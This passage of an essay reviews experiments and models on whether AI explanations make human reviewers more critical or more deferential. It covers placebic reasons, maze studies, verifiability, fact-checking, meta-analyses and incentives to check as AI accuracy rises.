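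Auditors, by contrast, need to know whether an algorithm treats groups differently, which no single case can reveal. The biographies experiment shows how badly case-by-case explanations can mislead them. Participants rated one model a full point fairer than the other, although both made the same mistakes about the same people. A table of error rates for men and women would have shown no difference between the two models.

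None of these purposes requires the reviewer to see the explanation before deciding. An employer could store it for the auditor and send it to the applicant with the rejection, while the recruiter sees only the application and the recommendation. The argument for showing it to the recruiter therefore has to be based on how it affects the recruiter's decisions.

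## The view that visible reasoning makes reviewers more deferential

Suppose an algorithm recommends rejecting a job applicant and cites an employment gap and a missing certificate. The recruiter can check both reasons, but they also make the recommendation look carefully considered. A recruiter who was leaning towards an interview may accept the recommendation without opening the application, because the reasons sound sensible.

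On this view, explanations raise the rate at which reviewers follow the algorithm, both when it is right (*a*) and when it is wrong (*b*). Pessimists expect *b* to rise more than *a*, since people already follow most right conclusions. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the effect, some with much better evidence than others.

### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment conducted at a university photocopier in New York. An experimenter approached people who were about to use the machine and asked to go first. Sometimes the experimenter gave no reason, sometimes a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and sometimes one that added nothing ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when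 given the real reason and 93% when given the empty one.

The empty reason had no effect when the experimenter had more pages to copy than the other person. In that case, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty one and 42% with the real one. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, and to its content when agreeing is a real inconvenience. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the famous rise from 60% to 93% was a rise from nine people to fourteen. When Valerie Folkes partly repeated the study in 1985, people distinguished between better and worse reasons even for small favours.

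Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a real one or an empty one. People reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. This result is suggestive at best, because the groups were tiny and trust ratings have been a poor guide to people's decisions.

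*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants followed the AI significantly more often when they also saw highlighted features or similar examples, even when the content of these displays was random. Random content cannot help anyone tell whether a review is fake, so this is unusually clear evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can persuade people.

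If the photocopier result carries over, the effect should fade when a mistake has consequences for the reviewer. In most experiments on decision-support tools, participants have little at stake, as with the small favour in the photocopier study. Jakubik and colleagues, for example, paid four cents for each right decision. A recruiter's decisions matter much more to the applicants, but a recruiter with two hundred applications to clear by Friday may treat each decision as minor too.

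### Explanations as a sign of competence

A recruiter might also assume that a tool works well because it provides an explanation. Designers of expert systems hoped explanations would have a similar effect, because they worried that professionals would ignore good advice.

Richard Ye and Paul Johnson published the best-known test in 1995. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered three types of explanation. A trace listed the steps that led to the conclusion, a justification gave the grounds for those steps, and a strategy described the system's overall approach to the problem. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications changed their minds most. The auditors were therefore most convinced by the type of explanation that Clancey had found missing from MYCIN, and that a physician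 would need in order to question a rule. Ye and Johnson counted greater acceptance as success and did not test whether the auditors could still recognise bad advice.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2003. Students looked at slides of terrain around Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted it at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even an aid that was more reliable than they were. Students who learned why the aid might err, for instance because shade from a tree can resemble a human figure, trusted it more and relied on it more, even when its accuracy did not justify it.

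Explaining the tool's weaknesses seems to have led students to excuse its errors, although this kind of explanation ought to be the most likely to make people critical. The students could have used it to doubt the aid on slides with heavy shade and trust it on the others, but having a general reason for the errors apparently made all of them easier to forgive. This helped students with a good aid, because they had been rejecting sound advice.

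Zana Buçinca and two colleagues suggested in 2021 that people form a general idea of how competent an AI is, treat explanations as evidence of that competence, and then stop checking individual recommendations. *In Search of Verifiability*, a review of experiments on AI advice, cites four studies in which explanations made people see an AI as more useful or feel more confident in their decisions. It cautions that neither change necessarily leads to better decisions.

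### Feeling informed and seeing too much

People also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then write out step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

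In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in users of AI, with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online. The participants, who had no technical background, studied how much each feature had contributed to individual predictions and formed an idea of how the model worked. After being tested on it, they rated their own understanding lower than before. A recruiter who has seen the tool cite the gap and the certificate a few times may likewise feel that they know how it works, and so have a reason to stop checking. However, the study measured how well people felt they understood the model and did not measure how that feeling affected their decisions.

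Detail can also distract reviewers. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw how much each bathroom, square foot and so on added to the price. Participants saw each flat's details, guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

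Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. They did not follow its ordinary predictions more closely than other participants did. But when the model priced an unusual flat much too high, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, they corrected the mistake less than people who saw only the price. In a later experiment the researchers drew attention to the odd combination of rooms, and this disadvantage largely disappeared.

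The transparent model seems to have shown people so many numbers that they overlooked the unusual bathroom count. It did not persuade them in the ordinary sense. This bears on the argument that premises are easier to judge than conclusions, because "three bathrooms" was a premise shown on the screen. Anyone could have seen that it was strange, but it was surrounded by a column of correct arithmetic.

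Highlighting may narrow attention in a similar way. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Samuel Carton and colleagues asked people to judge whether social-media comments were toxic. When software highlighted words or passages that pointed towards toxicity, participants wrongly flagged fewer comments as toxic but missed more that were, possibly because they paid less attention to the text without highlights. Their accuracy was about 52% with or without the highlighting.

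### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment that advocates of the persuasion view cite most. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They worked alone, with an AI that showed its answer and confidence, or with the same AI plus an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by either an algorithm or a human expert. For the law-school questions, an expert supplied the explanation. The AI was roughly as accurate as the participants, so there was plenty of room for each to correct the other.

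Schemmer and colleagues list the average accuracy in each condition. The ranges in the last column cover the different versions of the explanation.

| Task | Alone | AI answer and confidence | AI answer, confidence and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82.0% | 89.0% | 87.5–89.5% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 90.5% | 91.0–92.0% |
| Law-school questions | 58.0% | 69.5% | 68.0–70.0% |

Seeing the AI's answer and confidence helped people on all three tasks, but adding explanations brought almost no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the extra wrong answers they accepted roughly cancelled out the extra right ones.

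Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) separated persuasion from accuracy more explicitly in an experiment on diabetes, which Schemmer and colleagues also summarise. Participants chose insulin doses with advice from an AI. The researchers measured deference, which they called "persuasive power". People who saw rules or similar examples agreed with the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the advice, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose correctly.

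The increase in agreement does not appear in every study. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had participants predict either whether defendants would reoffend or how much people earned. An AI's predictions tended to help, but adding the rules behind them did not. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and seeing the rules did not change this tendency. Accuracy on the reoffending task was 63.9% with predictions alone and 60.0% with rules added; on the income task it was 70.0% and 73.0%. Each group had about fifty people, so neither result is strong evidence about rules in general.

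### A forecast of profit

A lending experiment by Jakubik and colleagues suggests that the type of explanation matters. They recruited 121 people online and gave each three practice cases with feedback, then twelve loan applications. An AI recommended whether to lend, and was right on eight of the twelve. One group saw only the recommendation. Another saw how much each feature, such as income or credit score, influenced the model. The last group saw predicted outcomes, the profit or loss in dollars that the model forecast for each choice.

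People followed the AI's wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with feature importance and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. The following table adds the rates for correct recommendations. Two of those rates are calculated from Jakubik and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Display | Followed when right (*a*) | Followed when wrong (*b*) | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
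| Recommendation only | 80% | 62% | 18 points | 65.9% |
| Feature importance | 82% | 62.5% | 19 points | 66.9% |
| Predicted outcomes | 84% | 71% | 13 points | 65.5% |

Predicted outcomes raised *b* by nine points and *a* by about four, the pattern pessimists expect. Jakubik and colleagues call the study a pilot, and the difference in overreliance could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). Most of the difference came from cases in which the screen showed a predicted loss. In those cases, people followed the recommendation 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for people who saw no explanation. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this from prospect theory, according to which losses weigh more heavily on people than equal gains.

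The two displays also differed in the information they gave about a particular loan. The importance scores described the model as a whole, so they were the same for all twelve applications, and participants could reasonably ignore them after the first. The predicted profit changed with every case, but it came from the same model as the recommendation, which was just the more profitable option. "Refuse, because lending would lose $900" therefore adds little to "refuse". Participants could not check the $900 figure, but it sounds like something they would regret ignoring.

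Some displays make people less deferential. In an experiment on identifying dog breeds by Andreas Fügener and colleagues, described by Schemmer and colleagues, people followed an AI less often when they could see how certain it was. Fügener and colleagues found that this group also trusted the AI less, and suspect that this is why they followed it less. The group had almost the same accuracy as people who saw only the AI's answer.

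### Whose decision it feels like

Explanations can expose reviewers to blame for an algorithm's errors, but they may also make reviewers feel less responsible for those errors. Reviewers who can see how an AI weighed the evidence may come to regard it as the decision-maker and feel less need to check its conclusions. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this idea, along with the idea that explanations signal competence, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026).

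Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how much each feature of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The AI was originally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered its input until it got half the cars wrong. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

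On average, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times in twelve, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. The advice therefore made the average participant slightly less accurate. After the last car, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these ratings. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Among people who gave it similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, with a standardised effect of −0.255. But people who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and responsible, and both ratings were associated with more harmful switches. This indirect effect was +0.428, about half through each rating, which left a total association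 of +0.173. People who found the AI more transparent also made more helpful switches, with a nearly identical total association (+0.174).

The model is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the figures suggest. The experiment randomly assigned who saw explanations, but all of these effects start from how transparent people found the AI, which was not randomized. The simple correlations in the study imply that people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches per twelve cars and 0.1 more helpful ones. Both differences could be due to chance.

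The beneficial direct effect also depends on the statistical adjustment. Without it, people who rated the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. The three ratings are strongly correlated (0.6 to 0.8), so adjusting one for the others can reverse the sign of its effect without revealing much about how participants thought. Participants gave the ratings at the end, so some may have rated the AI competent because they had just followed it several times.

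### What happens when the experiments are pooled

Schemmer and colleagues began with 393 articles and combined the results of nine in a meta-analysis, using standard deviations to put different tasks on one scale. In each study, separate groups of people did a classification task with different kinds of help, and the researchers reported their accuracy. People given an AI's predictions and explanations did much better than people working alone, by 0.59 standard deviations, but only 0.07 better than people given the predictions alone (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30).

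That second estimate combines eleven comparisons and 999 observations. In two of the comparisons, the "explanation" was only a statement of how confident the AI was. The largest gain, 1.36 standard deviations, came from the insulin experiment, where each group had about fifteen people. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so the average is little help in predicting the effect of a particular display.

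Haag (2026) repeated the exercise with 27 articles and 7,706 participants in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. This time, people performed slightly better with explanations than with predictions alone, by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). The benefit was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias: 0.28 where the risk was high, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.05 where it was low, a result that could be due to chance. Haag also found no significant difference in accuracy between highlighted features, similar cases and counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have changed the result).

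The standard deviation of individual accuracy in such experiments is typically five to ten percentage points, so 0.09 standard deviations is at most about one point. In the simplest version of the persuasion view, explanations only make people agree more, and do so equally for right and wrong conclusions. If that were true, the accuracy formula implies that a one-point gain with a tool that is right 75% of the time would take a rise in agreement of only about two points. Pooled accuracy cannot show whether explanations usually have little effect on deference, or whether they raise it by more and also make people worse at telling right conclusions from wrong ones, as the predicted profits appear to have done.

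*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared people using an AI with the better of the two working alone. The combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average. The gap was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, a difference too small to mean anything. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into explanations and more into how to divide tasks between people and AI. Their comparison is less direct than Haag's, because the conditions with and without explanations mostly come from different experiments on different tasks.

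An October 2026 analysis by the same team was more favourable to explanations. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a system of AI agents that finds and codes new experiments on generative AI. Its latest run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People gained more from working with an AI rather than alone when the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). The team treats this as a pattern to investigate, not as evidence that explanations caused the larger gain, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

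This finding also comes from comparing people who use an AI with people who don't, and the gains were larger when the AI outperformed the people at the task. In such experiments, people could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

### When agreeing more is sensible

A rise in agreement, even with wrong conclusions, doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking. Suppose a recruiter is right about 70% of applicants when working alone, and believes that a new tool is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 50% of the time. On average the tool would also be right 70% of the time, so the recruiter has no reason to prefer either answer when the two disagree.

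Now the tool displays its reasons, and they look sensible. If sensible reasons are twice as likely to come from the good tool as from the poor one, the chance that this is the good tool rises from one-half to two-thirds, and its expected accuracy rises from 70% to about 77%. If the recruiter and the tool tend to make different mistakes, the recruiter would now do best to follow the tool in every disagreement. The recruiter's expected accuracy then rises by nearly seven points, but the recruiter catches none of the tool's errors. An experimenter would record severe overreliance, although the recruiter read the reasons carefully and drew the right inference from them.

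The calculation depends on the two-to-one ratio. If a poor tool produces sensible-looking reasons as often as a good one, those reasons are no evidence of quality, and following the tool more because of them gains nothing on average. The experiment with random content is therefore stronger evidence of unjustified deference than the one by Bansal and colleagues. Participants who followed an AI more because of arbitrary highlights could not have learned anything about the review from them. Bansal's participants saw explanations with real content and may have had some reason to agree more, even if doing so did not improve their results.

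*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to check for such reasons. It estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the information in people's own judgments, and how much better it could do if it also had the explanation. In a reanalysis of an experiment on the sentiment of reviews, the explanations added very little to what people already knew, so there was little reason to expect them to raise accuracy. In another experiment, on spotting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. If agreement rises when explanations add as little as they did in the first experiment, new information about the text is unlikely to be the cause.

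Reviewers' effort doesn't show whether they are too deferential either. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet still followed it too little. Matschak and colleagues describe their results in terms of fast, intuitive thinking and slow, careful thinking, but acknowledge that they measured neither. Their participants also had little way to know better, because they got no feedback and the researchers had arranged for the software to be wrong, although it is fair to assume that commercial software can value a used car reasonably well.

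A reviewer can also follow an algorithm more because its explanation shows that it is right about the case. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists identified lung lesions more precisely when the AI explained its conclusions than when it gave only the conclusions. The researchers counted it as a good sign when people did not override the AI's correct decisions, and they were right to do so for those cases. An increase in *b* is more worrying, but how worrying depends on what the reviewers would have decided without the tool. The most convincing sign of harmful persuasion is that a reviewer changes a correct answer after seeing an explanation that contains no evidence against it.

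## The view that it depends on how easily the reasoning can be checked

Showing an algorithm's reasoning could make reviewers more critical in some cases and more deferential in others if they decide each time whether checking is worth the effort. A recruiter who sees the algorithm recommend "reject" can accept the recommendation at once or spend time finding out whether it is right. On this view, an explanation encourages criticism only when it lets the recruiter find out faster than by assessing the application from scratch. Otherwise, the recruiter has no more reason to check than before.

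### When a check is worth making

Let *p* now stand for the algorithm's accuracy as the reviewer sees it, which may differ from its real accuracy. Let *d* be the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from a missed error, and *c* the checking cost. The reviewer expects the algorithm to be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so a check saves (1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* on average, and it pays when

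(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* > *c*

Suppose the recruiter would give up ten minutes to avoid missing an error (*L* = 10) and finds four in five errors by checking (*d* = 0.8). If the recruiter thinks the tool is right 75% of the time, a check is worth up to 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2 minutes. If the recruiter thinks it is right 95% of the time, a check is worth up to 24 seconds.

If reading the application properly takes three minutes, neither recruiter will do it. Suppose the tool now displays its reasons, and comparing them with the application takes one minute. The recruiter who thinks the tool is 75% accurate starts checking. But the reasons may look so professional that this recruiter's estimate rises to 95%. A check is then worth 24 seconds, less than the minute it takes, so the recruiter accepts the recommendation without one. The explanation has made checking quicker but has also removed the recruiter's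 reason to do it. With a one-minute check, the recruiter stops checking once perceived accuracy passes 1 − *c*/(*d*·*L*), or 87.5%.

An explanation can also change *d*. If its facts are true but the algorithm drew a bad inference from them, a recruiter who checks only the facts will find nothing wrong. If that lowers *d* to 0.3, a check is worth only 45 seconds, even to someone who rates the tool at 75%.

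*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a similar condition from a fuller model of a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Here *L* is what the worker gains by correcting an error, minus the effort of redoing the task, adjusted for the chance of getting it wrong again. The paper finds that tiny differences in how well people can verify an AI's work may lead to sharply different behaviour. In the recruiter's case, a check is worth making at 75% if it takes 1.9 minutes but not if it takes 2.1.

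The inequality also counts only the reviewer's own loss. When a recruiter wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may lose a job and the employer a good supervisor, while the recruiter loses nothing. Huang and colleagues show that workers can therefore check less than their employer would like without being biased or mistaken.

### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea by having 731 online participants solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 grids, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

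The explanation was the AI's route to the exit. One version highlighted the route on the maze, and another listed the moves in words beside the maze ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would see the mistake. Participants first practised with feedback, both alone and with the AI, then did the test mazes without feedback.

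In the first study, 170 people saw only the AI's answers and another 170 also saw highlighted routes. Half of each group did 30 easy and medium mazes, and the other half did 15 hard ones. The second study added 170 people who saw written routes, and the fourth paid 114 people either one cent or fifty cents for each hard maze they solved. The table gives the estimated reductions in overreliance, which appear to be in log-odds. On that scale, 1.74 means the odds of following a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route.

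| Comparison | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of answer only | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route instead of answer only | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route instead of answer only | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route instead of written route | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
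| Fifty cents instead of one cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Highlighted route instead of answer only, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

On hard mazes, which take a long time to solve alone but are quick to check by tracing a line, highlighted routes reduced overreliance on the algorithm. People's accuracy on those mazes also rose. Written routes, which people had to transfer to the maze one step at a time, made no detectable difference at any level of difficulty. The result for written routes is a problem for the persuasion view, according to which even an explanation nobody checks should make people agree more.

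The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker than it looks in the table. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a benefit on medium mazes and didn't find one. They count their prediction of no difference on easy mazes as confirmed, but the interval for that result is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. The comparison of highlighted and written routes is more reliable, because it varied only the effort of checking and gave nearly the same result twice.

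The third study used displays meant to make mistakes impossible to miss. Sixteen people saw a highlighted route that stopped when it hit a wall, and fifteen saw one that turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the fifteen who saw the blue line followed a wrong answer, but with so few people, as many as 18% of a larger population might still do so at least occasionally. No real tool would need the blue line, because software that can change the color at a wall has already detected that the route is invalid and could look for another.

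The last study measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for doing it with the AI's route as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller amount after each choice until the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. They valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work, which is some evidence that people weigh effort as assumed in the model.

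Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. It is easy to tell whether a beer review is positive without an explanation, and the law-school explanations used by Bansal and colleagues were about as hard to follow as the questions. The team's own first experiment had the same problem. It used questions about Wikipedia articles, with one paragraph of text in the easy version and five in the hard one. The researchers stopped early when the effects looked small. Many participants had skimmed the five paragraphs for key words.

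Mazes were therefore a second choice that suited the theory better. The maze results support the claim in the paper's title, that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they don't show how often real tasks have the same structure. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few ways of producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

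### Which answers an explanation can verify

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that such explanations are rare because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the answer is correct. They compare good explanations to the certificates computer scientists use for hard problems. Colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a very long search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border.

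A route through a maze works the same way, as does a quotation from a trusted source that answers a factual question. If the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and the tool highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone.

The same kind of highlighting fails on a film review. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI classes a review as positive and highlights the reviewer's delight at the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A person can discover that only by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was meant to help with.

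Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. A line to one exit shows that a route exists but not that the other routes are longer. Fok and Weld expect that this line alone would not help, but that lines to all three exits would. Nobody had tested that prediction when they made it.

Predictions about people are even harder to check. A reviewer can't verify a forecast that a defendant will reoffend from a list of the features behind it, because the outcome also depends on things that haven't happened yet. Similarly, a recruiter can look up an applicant's forklift certificate, but nothing in the application can prove that the applicant would be a bad supervisor.

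The recruiter may still find that a stated reason is false, but that doesn't prove the conclusion wrong, because an algorithm can be right for the wrong reason. Fok and Weld point out that the recruiter then has to assess the application from scratch and saves no time. They add that obviously bad reasons are uncommon, because algorithms often make mistakes for reasons that look credible.

Verifiability is separate from faithfulness. A highlighted route proves that an exit is correct even if the software found the exit by another method and drew the route afterwards. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but no one could use it to tell whether a particular decision is right. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for judging a single decision.

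They also show that a verifiable explanation can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose an AI sorts pictures into a thousand categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept the AI's correct answers and sort the rest unaided, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Fok and Weld sort 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanations let people verify its answers. In the five tasks where they did, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the remaining three, it did better, but so did people shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. The match between verifiable explanations and better performance is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves,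 when the studies' results were already known. The five successes also all involved mazes or question answering, so they provide little evidence about lending, medicine or hiring.

### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

Fact-checking is a fairer test than mazes, because people do it for a living and the sources aren't always conclusive. For *Show me the evidence*, published in January 2026, Greta Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. It was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two documents that the AI had based its verdict on, and they had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

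One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also saw a narrative explanation of the verdict, with quotations from the documents. The third group saw a narrative describing which passages had raised or lowered the AI's confidence.

| Display | Used verdict when right (*a*) | Used verdict when wrong (*b*) | Gap | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 37 points | 83% |
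| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points | 55% |

People opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often they used right or wrong verdicts. The ease-of-checking view can account for this, because the explanations quoted the relevant passages and a reader could often skip the second document without missing much. Some readers may instead have stopped because the prose persuaded them. In that case *b* should have risen, but with about 70 people in each group, a rise of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

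Two features of the experiment probably made people look more careful than they would be at work. They didn't have to do the extra research they asked for, so doubting the AI made no more work for them. They could also open the documents beside the claim with a click, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow a link to another site, and only 10–28% did.

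Everyone in this experiment had the documents, so it can't show how well people would do with evidence instead of an explanation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their participants judged whether sentences written by a language model were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority verdict of people working without it was correct for 71.3%.

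The team tested ten versions of the AI's help. Search results and selected quotations improved people's judgments when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. The quotations lowered *c* without giving people a conclusion to trust. But this kind of display avoids the conflict between the two effects by leaving out the recommendation, which is the main thing a decision-support tool provides.

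As participants gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the versions that displayed the AI's judgment began to make people less accurate. Practised fact-checkers can presumably find good sources quickly by themselves, so showing them sources saves less effort. Similarly, a display that makes checking much easier for a new recruiter may do little for one with ten years' experience.

### Why better algorithms need stronger incentives

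When an algorithm makes fewer errors, each check is worth less. The table shows how long a check can take and still be worthwhile if a missed error loses the recruiter the equivalent of ten minutes. It also shows how large that loss would have to be to justify a one-minute check. Both columns assume that a check finds 80% of errors.

| Accuracy as the reviewer sees it | Longest worthwhile check | Loss that justifies a one-minute check |
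|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 90% | 48 seconds | 12.5 minutes |
| 95% | 24 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 5 seconds | 125 minutes |
| 99.9% | half a second | 1,250 minutes |

At 99%, even the ten-second search for a forklift certificate is no longer worth the recruiter's time. An employer could restore the motive to check by paying for correct decisions, but the payment has to grow as fast as the figures in the last column. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

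*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. If an employer pays a fixed sum for each correct decision, and workers care only about their average pay and effort, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − *p*) to sustain any given level of effort. Spot checks on a random sample don't solve the problem, because a worker who accepts everything will pass nearly all of them. More elaborate bonuses might slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the cost rises without limit as errors become rarer.

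Their remedy is to plant errors in a known share of cases and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If one case in twenty contains a planted error, a bonus worth 25 minutes of a reviewer's time is enough to justify a one-minute check (0.05 × 0.8 × 25 = 1), however rarely the algorithm itself makes errors.

An employer might also decide that review is no longer worth the money. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes how a rational firm could delay adopting a better tool, rely on the tool completely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable tool that keeps its staff alert. In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, firms do better with tools that fail on predictable kinds of cases. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and all its errors concern career changers, who make up a fifth of applicants. The tool is wrong about a quarter of the career changers, so checking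 their applications is worth two minutes each, and the recruiter can safely accept its decisions on everyone else.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how an algorithm's quality affected 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one. The model predicts the loss of effort but not the loss of accuracy, since recruiters who check less because the algorithm is good should normally still benefit from its quality.

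### Cheap checks that people skip

People often don't check reasoning even when checking takes almost no effort, so effort can't be the whole explanation. Shaw and Nave took their puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but simple addition shows this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Even with payment and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

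If the participants who overlooked the three bathrooms in a one-bedroom New York flat never noticed anything to check, they can't have decided that checking would take too much effort. The inequality describes a choice about whether to check, but people often don't make that choice because they haven't noticed anything that needs checking.

Some people avoid free information, as Chan's loan officers did when they had money at stake. In the inequality, a free check at worst finds nothing, but the officers seem to have expected that checking would make them feel worse about the profitable choice.

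The view also explains little about what people do after they check. Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers' reduced effort only slightly affected the quality of what they found out for themselves, and that overconfidence was the larger problem. Making checks easier could worsen this, because overconfident reviewers would have more chances to think they have found an error. To cover such cases, the inequality would need another term for correct conclusions that people overturn because they checked.

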